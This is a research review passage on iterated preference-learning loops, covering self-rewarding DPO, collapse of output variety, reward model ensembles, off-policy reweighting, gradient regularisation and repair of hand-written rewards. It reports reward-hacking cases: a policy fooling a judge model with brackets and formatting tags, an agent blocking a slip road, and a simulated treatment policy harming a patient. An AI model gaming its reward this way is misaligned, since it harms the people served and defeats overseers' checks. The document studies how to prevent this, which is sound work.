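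The policy can also supply the labels through its implicit reward. Lin and colleagues tested this with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained it with DPO on existing labels, then ran two more rounds on new prompts, using either the implicit reward or a separate reward model to choose the pairs. The table gives the length-adjusted share of responses that beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

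| Source of labels | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The separate reward model added nearly four points and the implicit reward added one, and both loops barely improved after the first round. Judging may be easier to learn than writing, as Swamy and colleagues suggest. But *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports better results for the implicit reward. Two rounds raised the same kind of win rate by more than eight points for both starting models, and the method was competitive with separate reward models trained on the same data.

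Labels from the implicit reward contain no new judgements. Suppose training on human labels doubles the probability of response *a* relative to *b*, compared with the reference policy. The implicit reward then scores *a* higher than *b* by β log 2. If those scores supply the next round's labels, and the policy fits them exactly with the same β and the current policy as the new reference, the ratio doubles again, to four times its original value. This happens whether or not *a* is really better. The method therefore strengthens whatever the policy generalised from the original labels, and helps when most of that was right.

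In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the policy judge responses in words. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate a response, then ran rounds of three steps each.

1. The policy wrote four responses to each new prompt.
2. The same policy scored each response out of five, three times over, and the team averaged the scores.
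3. The policy trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The team discarded ties.

GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time before the first round, 15.4% after it, and 20.4% after the second. The policy also became a better judge, so its second set of labels was better than its first. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They also expect the gains to level off.

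### Collapse with correct labels

A policy trained over several rounds can lose variety even if every label is right. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this using identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that rewards a response for its chance of beating others. The best policy for one round is

π ∝ π_ref · softmax(βPμ).

Here P is a table of the probability that each response beats every other response, and μ is the distribution of the responses that people compared. Pμ is therefore each response's average chance of winning. A larger β means a weaker penalty in this formula, whereas in DPO it means a stronger one.

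Suppose people prefer response a to response b 70% of the time, and these are the only two responses. A response has a 50% chance against itself, so on average a wins 0.5μ_a + 0.7μ_b of its comparisons and b wins 0.3μ_a + 0.5μ_b. The difference is 0.2 for any μ. With β = 5, each round multiplies the odds of a by e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7, relative to the reference policy.

If the reference stays fixed at 50% for each response, response a's share is 73% after one round and stays there. If each policy becomes the next reference, the odds multiply again every round. Chen and colleagues use a number α for the cases in between, where the reference is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α).

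| α | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed reference) | 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 73% | 82% | 85% | 87% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 73% | 87% | 94% | 97% | 99.995% |
| 1 (refreshed reference) | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

DPO does the same. With DPO's β set to 1 and a fixed reference, a's share is 70%, which matches people's preferences. If the reference is refreshed each round, the share rises to 84%, 93% and 97% in the next three rounds. A fixed reference is not enough if the penalty is weak. With DPO's β at 0.1, the share is 99.98% after the first round.

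This collapse happens without any generalisation error, because each response has its own probability, as in a lookup table, and the preferences in P are exact. It is therefore a different problem from overrated behaviour, and a better reward model would not prevent it. In tests, the policy's win rate against the starting policy keeps rising from 50% towards 60% as a's share grows, whereas overoptimisation eventually lowers it. But the policy stops producing the response that 30% of people preferred, which also removes the chance to collect new labels on it.

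*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for models retrained on a selection of their own output. Even when the rewards are fixed and everyone agrees on them, the share of responses that are clearly worse than the best shrinks exponentially.

### When the policy cycles or settles

Chen and colleagues prove that collapse is certain with a refreshed reference if people's preferences rank the responses consistently and are at least as strong between responses further apart in the ranking. With α below 1, the best response's eventual share still approaches 100% as βλ/(1 − α) grows, where λ is the fraction of comparisons sampled from the current policy and the rest come from a fixed source. Adding responses from a fixed source does not help in the two-response example, because a's advantage is 0.2 against any mixture.

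Preferences can also go in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If each of three responses beats the next with probability 0.5 + a, equal shares are unstable when

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

With a = 0.2, β = 5 and λ = 1, the left side is 0.33 for a fixed reference, so a small departure from equal shares dies out. With a refreshed reference it is 1.33, and the departure grows by about 15% a round. The policy then favours each response in turn and never settles. Retraining with a separate reward model can also oscillate, but in the length example this happened because the reward model was too simple to fit the true reward.

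For any table of preferences, the policy is sure to converge to a single stable point if

α + (βλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1,

where the norm measures how far the preferences are from even. In the rock-paper-scissors example, this guarantees stability only for α below 0.13, while instability begins at about 0.82. The rule is cautious, and it can never certify a fully refreshed reference.

To test the theory on human ratings, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked a quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference. This gave 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. They ran the update formula for 3,000 rounds on each table. Raising α or βλ made the policy oscillate more on the tables with cycles and concentrate more on those with a consistent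 ranking. Comparing pairs on different qualities makes cycles more likely than comparing them all on one, so these counts do not measure how common cycles are in practice. The experiment involved no language model, so it isolates the effect of repetition from that of generalisation.

### When the judge changes with the policy

Self-judging adds another risk, because training the policy to write also changes how it judges. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's verdicts on its own responses agreed with GPT-5's. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond safely and flipped some of its correct verdicts to lower the agreement.

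With no flips, initial agreement was 84.8%, and three rounds raised response quality, as rated by GPT-5, from 89.9% to 92.2%. At 80.6% agreement, quality barely changed, and at 72.1% it fell by 13.3 points. A fairly small drop in the judge's accuracy was therefore enough to make training reduce quality rather than raise it, though the threshold varied between models and tasks.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen judge to separate the harm done by bad labels from the harm done by the loop. Both versions had the same first update. At 72.1% agreement, quality then fell by a further 12.8 points with self-judging and by 0.1 with the frozen judge, so almost all of that further loss came from the judge changing along with the policy. At 17% agreement, the further falls were 48.8 and 6.0 points.

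Their remedy limits how far learning to write can generalise to judging. The team finds the parameter directions that most affect a small set of test verdicts, then suppresses the part of each training update along those directions. In the update formula, this brings K between the new labels and the test verdicts close to zero. This made self-rewarding training more robust when the team deliberately tampered with the prompts, and preserved its benefits when they did not.

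The training signal can fade even when the judge is accurate. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold over four rounds, because the policy's worst responses improved along with its best. The DPO gradient is proportional to ∇log π(a) − ∇log π(b), where a is the chosen response and b the rejected one, so it approaches zero as the two become alike.

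They therefore took the rejected response from the initial model whenever that model's worst response scored lower than the current policy's. They also trained a temporary next version of the policy to supply better responses for the chosen side of each pair. With both changes, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against a version of GPT-4 was 29.4% after two rounds, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding training. Using only the old rejected responses gave 29.1%, but took four rounds.

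This remedy has its own danger, because it trains the policy away from the initial model in every way that the two sets of responses differ. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested a simplified version in which the latest model's response was always preferred to the initial model's. They first gave the models a mild trait, such as superstitious optimism. Over repeated rounds of DPO the trait grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme, while the text stayed mostly coherent. Restarting from the initial model each round, with only the new data carried over, mostly stopped the growth. Because the labels did not depend on quality, the experiment shows what the pairing can do without a good judge, not what happened to Wang and colleagues' models.

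### Using comparisons to repair the training data

Roe and colleagues found far less amplification when models simply imitated the previous model's output and restarted each time. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) uses imitation and restarts to cope with unreliable labels. In most of its experiments, a small language model wrote example responses for a larger one and compared the larger one's responses. The tasks were mathematics, database code and following instructions safely.

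Imitating the flawed examples made the larger model better than its supervisor. Further rounds of DPO on the supervisor's comparisons then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. Ye and colleagues say this is because a weak KL penalty lets the policy overoptimise the faulty labels, while a strong one stops it from moving far enough to unlearn the mistakes it copied from the examples. When a perfect judge supplied the comparisons, DPO did improve the model.

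Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to edit the examples.

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new response with the existing example.
4. Replace the examples that lose, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
5. Train a fresh model on the edited dataset.

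A wrong comparison here spoils one example but does not directly push the policy away from anything. The fresh model then generalises from the whole dataset, without starting from the last model's weights.

Ye and colleagues argue that the data will improve as long as the supervisor picks the better response more than half the time, but this also requires reasonably good replacements. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time. If 100 replacements would correct an error and 100 would introduce one, the supervisor accepts 70 corrections and 30 new errors, for a net gain of 40. If only 40 would correct an error and 160 would introduce one, it accepts 28 corrections and 48 new errors, and the data get worse. In their tests, replacing examples automatically, without the comparisons, lowered performance.

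Label refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. It also did better in a study with people, who had one to two minutes to write each example and up to a minute for each comparison. DPO improved quickly and then levelled off with a weak penalty, and improved slowly with a strong one. People accepted fewer replacements in the second round than in the first, so the gains may shrink with repetition. Ye and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on a separate reward model, which might be less affected by unreliable labels than DPO is.

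## What repeated rounds achieve, and choices that limit the harm

Wolf and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether later rounds get better or worse. They ran four rounds of the loop with a separate reward model and varied which labels, reward models and policies carried over from one round to the next.

Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, already trained on example responses from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for chatbots. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model picked the better response in each pair. A new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from these labels. The policy then trained on the new model's scores for 6,000 steps of PPO, using unlabelled instructions. The team ran most versions with eight random seeds and measured the true reward,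 which was the seven-billion-parameter model's score, on 2,000 other instructions.

The KL penalty was only 0.0001 per unit of divergence, so a divergence of 200 subtracted 0.02 points from the policy's reward. Preventing overoptimisation therefore depended almost entirely on the reward model, which made the experiment a demanding test.

In round 1, the true reward rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By round 4, policies that restarted from the initial policy each round kept a positive true reward at similar divergences. The learned and true scores moved closer with each round. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds.

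Wolf and colleagues also checked whether the learned scores had the right distribution. They rescaled the learned and true scores to the same mean and spread, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In each round the discrepancy fell and then rose as the policy moved further away, most rapidly in round 1. This fits the other results, but the measure doesn't account for which response received which score, so a reward model that gave the right set of scores to the wrong responses would have a discrepancy of zero.

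### Keeping the old labels

The team compared three ways of using labels from earlier rounds, restarting the policy each time. In round 4, they trained the reward model on the newest 1,000 labels, a sample of 1,000 spread over all the rounds, or all 4,000. Pooling all the labels worked best, with a consistent lead at divergences between 50 and 200. The mixed sample did slightly better than the newest labels alone.

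Since the mixed sample was the same size as the newest set, its small advantage suggests that pooling helps mainly by supplying more labels. All three versions required the same 4,000 labels, so discarding old ones saved only computation. With pooling, the reward models train on 10,000 pairs in total over four rounds (1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000) instead of 4,000.

Round 4 went much better than round 1 even with only the newest 1,000 labels. A larger dataset can't explain that gain, so the fresh labels must have helped. The result also suggests that generalisation can help. A restarted policy at first writes responses like the initial policy's, but the newest labels compare responses from the last round's policy, so the reward model guided early training without labels on similar responses.

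The experiment did not include a version that collected all 4,000 labels on the initial policy in one round, so it doesn't show how much four rounds improve on one. Pooling labels was safer here than it might be with human labellers, because the labeller's standard never changed and old labels stayed valid.

### Restarting the policy

Wolf and colleagues also varied where the policy started each round. With interpolation, its starting parameters were

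start of round k = (1 − η) · start of round k − 1 + η · end of round k − 1.

If η = 0, every round starts from the policy's first checkpoint, and if η = 1, each round starts where the last one ended.

Restarting from the first checkpoint was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the last round overoptimised again in round 2, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Restarted policies improved every round with the same label sampling method, so the choice of labels does not explain why the continued policies failed. The team attributes the failure partly to the policy's loss of variety during prolonged training.

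Interpolation gave steady gains on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. It worked better with the larger reward model, perhaps because the policy degraded less in the early rounds.

Restarting the policy each round discards its earlier training. After four rounds, the team has run 24,000 steps of policy training, but the final policy has had only 6,000 of them. Restarting also limits how far the final policy can improve on the first one. Wolf and colleagues expect that interpolation might catch up with more rounds, but they did not test this.

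### What the four rounds imply about generalisation

These results are evidence against the strong claim that reward model generalisation makes later rounds worse in general. When the team pooled the labels and restarted the policy, later rounds were better than the first, although the reward model still scored unlabelled responses. The worst failures came from carrying an overoptimised policy into the next round. A reward model's errors can therefore harm later rounds through the policy trained on them, even if the next reward model corrects those errors.

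The larger reward models also did better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more expressive reward models are more dangerous. But increasing their size from 70 to 160 million parameters may change capacity, accuracy and spread together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generalisation.

The experiment also provides little evidence about behaviour that the reward model underrates. The average true reward can rise while the policy stops producing a rare but even better response. Restarting partly hides this problem, because the initial policy produces the lost behaviour again. The team did not measure interference directly either.

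The models were small, and a more capable policy might find errors that a 410-million-parameter one never reaches. The labeller was a neural network trained on preferences, so a smaller network may learn its judgements more easily than people's. If the two networks overrate the same responses, the measured true reward will not reveal it.

There is no theoretical guarantee that the loop would converge if it continued. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy, which generally violates the condition under which Perdomo and colleagues proved convergence.

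### Cautious scores from several reward models

The loop produces a new reward model every round, so a team can combine several without training extra ones. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters into a single network.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores gave no significant gain over using the newest reward model alone. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both worked much better, and by round 4 they performed nearly as well as pooling the labels. However, both methods require running every reward model on every response, which means four models by round 4. Averaging the models' parameters leaves only one model to run, and at the smaller size it performed similarly to averaging the scores.

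Taking the lowest score is the most cautious way to combine the models' scores. If one of four reward models overrates a response by three points and the others score it correctly, the average is too high by 0.75 but the minimum is right. The policy can then exploit an error only if all four models make it.

Taking the minimum also makes underrating worse. If one of the four models scores a response three points too low, the average falls by 0.75, but the minimum can fall by three. With β = 1, that error would roughly halve the response's weight in the new policy under the average, and divide it by about 20 under the minimum.

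Combining reward models from different rounds can also let an old model block a correction. In the running example, the first reward model gave steady running a score of −1.8 because an earlier attempt had ended in a fall. Suppose new labels lead the newest model to score it at +2. The average of the two scores is 0.1, but the minimum is still −1.8, and no amount of new evidence can raise it while the first model remains in the set. Using the minimum gives steady running about 45 times less weight than using the newest model alone. Exploration bonuses have the opposite effect, because they raise scores where there is little evidence.

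Taking the minimum across models also requires their scores to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not set. If one model's scores were all 100 points higher than the others', its score would never be the minimum, so it would have no effect even when it scored a response low relative to its other scores.

All the reward models in this experiment started from the same base network, so they probably shared some errors. The older ones also had to score responses unlike any they had trained on. These two factors may explain why averaging helped less here at the smaller size than in the grid task of McKinney and colleagues, where it protected new policies from overrated cells.

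### Reweighting old labels

An alternative is to keep all the labels but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues call this off-policy corrected reward modelling. It targets distribution shift, especially when the reward model is too simple to fit every region at once. For a labelled pair of responses a and b, the weight is

w = [π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)] · [π_new(b|x) / π_old(b|x)],

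where π_old is the policy that produced the labelled responses. If a has become four times as likely and b half as likely, the pair counts double. If both have become a tenth as likely, it counts for 1%. The weighted loss on the old labels then has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on labels from the new policy. Unlike the correction of Gauthier and colleagues, which consulted the true labeller during policy training, this needs no new judgements.

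Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. The bound on the reward model's extra loss scales with W/√N, where W is the largest weight and N is the number of labels. A largest weight of 10 therefore requires 100 times as many labels as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

The full method trains the policy in stages of 100,000 samples. After each stage, it recalculates the weights, trains a new reward model, resets the network that PPO uses to predict future reward, and makes the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty. An eight-billion-parameter reward model was used both to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries from the starting policy and to evaluate the trained policies. With a one-billion-parameter policy and three random seeds, the share of summaries it rated above the reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% after three stages. Larger policies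 gained 9 to 28 percentage points, but each of these comparisons used a single seed.

Most of this gain seems to come from updating the reference policy, but the tests of individual parts of the method used a single run each.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the prediction network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving reference policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
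| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained over three stages. The remaining 4.2 points may not come from reweighting, because the weights were almost equal. To reduce noise, the team limited each weight to at most 10 and then flattened the weights by raising each to the power of 0.001. As a result, no pair could count for more than 1.0023 times its usual amount, and a pair that had become a million times less likely still counted for 98.6% of its usual amount. Results showed no clear trend when the weights were flattened less. A useful control would retrain the reward model at each stage with all the weights equal, but the published ablations do not include this.

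In the two-dimensional toy problem, where the team did not flatten the weights, the reward model became accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward. This is better evidence for the mechanism, though the task is much simpler.

The extra computation is modest. Ordinary PPO took 549 minutes on eight GPUs and the full method took 653, or 19% more. The method also requires knowing how likely each labelled response was under the policy that wrote it, which rules out many public datasets.

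Full reweighting can worsen the problem of underrated behaviour, because it discounts old evidence about a behaviour when the policy produces little new evidence about it. In the example with the generalising reward model, the share of shuffling rises from 33% to 96% and the share of steady running falls to 2.1%. An old label in which steady running beats shuffling would then keep only 18% of its original weight.

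### Keeping the policy where scores change gradually

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steer the policy towards responses that the reward model is likely to score correctly, without changing the reward model itself. They assume that the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, so a sudden jump in the learned score is probably an error. For instance, adding a few brackets to a wrong answer should not make it a good one.

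Gradient regularisation discourages the policy from settling on such sharp peaks. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient of the policy's average score with respect to its parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the method calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again. The difference shows how quickly the slope is changing.

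The theory connects sharp peaks in the learned reward to higher Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose the learned scores of two similar responses differ by more than three points, but their true rewards differ by at most 0.5. The reward model then gives the higher-scored response at least a 95% chance of being preferred, when the true chance is at most 62%. If a tenth of the policy's pairs are like this, the reward model's loss is at least 0.02 higher than the true reward's. The part of the argument that links flat regions to fewer such pairs assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it does not strictly apply to language models.

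Even so, the expected pattern appeared in a summarisation task. When the policy trained beyond the point where its score stopped rising, the gradient shrank and the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell. The reward model had not changed, so the policy must have moved to responses that the reward model scored more accurately.

This happened while the team periodically reset the reference policy to the current one, which may explain why a moving reference had such a large effect in the reweighting experiments. In theory, the best policy after i resets is the same as with a fixed reference and a KL penalty of β/i. But weakening the penalty alone did not match the results with resets, so the path of training also seems to matter.

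The direct form of gradient regularisation did better still in most tests. In one of them, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels for AlpacaFarm and compared the trained policies' responses with reference responses. The table shows how often the policies' responses won.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
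| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation helped most when the reward model was weak. Resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation with the most accurate of three reward models at the middle size.

A test with a language model as judge shows the protection against overrating more clearly. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on school mathematics problems, using scores from 1 to 5 given by a judge that had the correct answers. With no penalty, the policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In similar runs with no penalty, a smaller policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags.

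The method adds little training time. In experiments with harder mathematics problems, each policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took about 1% longer. These experiments did not collect new preference labels between rounds, so they show that the method limits overoptimisation within a round, but not how it affects repeated rounds with new labels.

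Some overrated regions have no sharp peak. In the length example, the learned score rises by the same amount for each extra word. If the policy's only parameter is its average length, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the penalty is constant and gradient regularisation would not stop the responses from growing too long. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could even favour flat regions where the score is wrong, though they did not observe this.

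Gradient regularisation could also steer the policy away from good behaviour that occupies a narrow region. For example, a correct proof can differ from a wrong one by a single line, so the true reward may peak sharply at the correct proof, and the method does not distinguish such a peak from an error in the reward model.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Every method so far starts with a reward model that learns everything from labels. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward written by a person and use labels only to correct it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, suits tasks where people can describe roughly what they want but miss some way of exploiting the description. The repaired reward is

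r(τ) = r_hand(τ) + g(τ),

where τ is a trajectory and g is a correction that a neural network learns. Each round has four steps.

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Sample trajectories from that policy and from a fixed reference policy.
3. Label pairs with one trajectory from each policy, and add them to all the earlier labels.
4. Learn the correction again from the full set.

The reference policy provides contrast that the trained policy may have lost. For example, it can produce trajectories without a flaw that now appears in all of the trained policy's trajectories.

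The loss for the correction has three parts. With a as the preferred trajectory in each pair and b as the other, it is

L(g) = − Σ log σ(r(a) − r(b))

+ λ₁ · average of [g(a)² + g(b)²] over pairs that the hand-written reward ranks correctly

+ λ₂ · average of g(a)² over pairs that it ranks wrongly.

The first line is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second keeps the correction small where the hand-written reward already agrees with the labeller, which limits how far a label's effect can spread to scores that were already right. The third discourages raising the score of the preferred trajectory in a misranked pair, so the easiest way to fit the label is to lower the score of the rejected trajectory. Both penalties weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the labels can eventually override them.

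A small example shows why the direction matters. The hand-written reward scores trajectory *a* at 2, trajectory *b* at 5 and an unlabelled trajectory *c* at 4. A labeller prefers *a* to *b*, and training continues until *a* leads by three points. If each trajectory has its own correction, the ordinary loss raises *a* and lowers *b* by the same amount, so *a* ends at 5 and *b* at 2. The next policy then produces *a*, which the reference policy had already produced. With the full loss, *a* stays close to 2 and *b* falls to about −1, so the next policy produces *c*, and one label is enough to find the best trajectory if that is *c*.

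### Four tasks with faulty rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | What a policy trained on it does | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates real governments |
| Diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Saves money and harms the patient | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller |
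| Traffic | Measures average speed, not journey time | Blocks the slip road so other cars cannot join | Imitates a few runs of simulated human driving |
| Tomatoes | Counts tomatoes as watered when they only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

A program with access to the true reward generated noisy labels. Each round used 361 labels for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for diabetes and 6,241 for the pandemic. The researchers acknowledge that collecting this many labels from human experts would be too expensive.

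After the first round of labels, no rival method did significantly better than reward repair on any task. On every task except traffic, reward repair significantly beat each rival in at least one round. These comparisons used nine random seeds. The repaired rewards also produced policies better than the reference policy on all four tasks.

Learning a reward from scratch went wrong in the tomato task. Trajectories that visited more tomatoes always won the labelled comparisons, so the reward model learned to give points for standing on a tomato square, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit. The policy therefore stayed on one tomato, and its performance rose and fell as new labels arrived.

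A rival method also learned a correction to the hand-written reward, but it used the ordinary loss and compared only trajectories from its own policy. That policy headed for the sprinkler, so the comparisons favoured trajectories that passed more tomatoes on the way. Later policies kept visiting the same tomatoes and never explored the rest of the grid. The method therefore had two problems, overrated behaviour at the sprinkler and good behaviour that the policy never sampled.

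Removing both penalties from the repair method made training less stable and reduced performance on all four tasks. Removing only one was still harmful in the pandemic and diabetes tasks. A randomly initialised reference policy worked almost as well as the usual one, so the reference mainly has to behave differently from the trained policy. The hand-written reward matters more. Replacing it with a random neural network in the tomato task kept the method from reaching near-optimal performance.

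McKinney and colleagues had found that reward models learned in a loop can fail when used to train new policies, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested for this. They trained fresh policies on the finished rewards for the traffic, diabetes and pandemic tasks, and these policies were close to optimal. Training for longer than in the loop maintained or improved performance on traffic and the pandemic but eventually reduced it on diabetes. The diabetes reward therefore still overrated some behaviour that a policy could learn with more training.

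The loop's design may partly explain the good results with fresh policies. In these three tasks, every round restarted the policy from the reference policy, kept all the labels and learned the correction from scratch. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting and pooling labels worked best in their language-model loop too. Restarting also means that the reward has to guide a policy through early learning in every round, which is what a fresh policy needs.

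### When caution stops the search

Reward repair mainly protects against overrating behaviour, and because it is cautious, it can leave better behaviour undiscovered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a simple case in which one correction leads the policy to a trajectory better than the reference policy's. The repaired reward ranks these two trajectories correctly, so later comparisons don't change it. A third trajectory is better than both, but the hand-written reward scores it too low. Neither policy produces this trajectory, so it never appears in the preference labels.

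Their theory is consistent with this limit. They prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but not that it is the best policy available. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including error-free labels and exhaustive comparisons between the two policies.

A version of the method with extra exploration has a stronger guarantee. It measures how uncertain the reward is for each pair of policies that could still be optimal. If comparing the trained policy with the reference policy would not be informative enough, it compares the most uncertain pair instead. The total true reward lost over T rounds then grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features. The extra exploration was not used in the four tasks because the calculation is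 intractable there.

In practice, the method coped with some hand-written rewards that were too pessimistic. In one version of the tomato task, the reward penalised visits to several tomatoes that the policy should have watered. Reward repair still reached near-optimal performance, but it needed more labels than when the hand-written reward was too generous.
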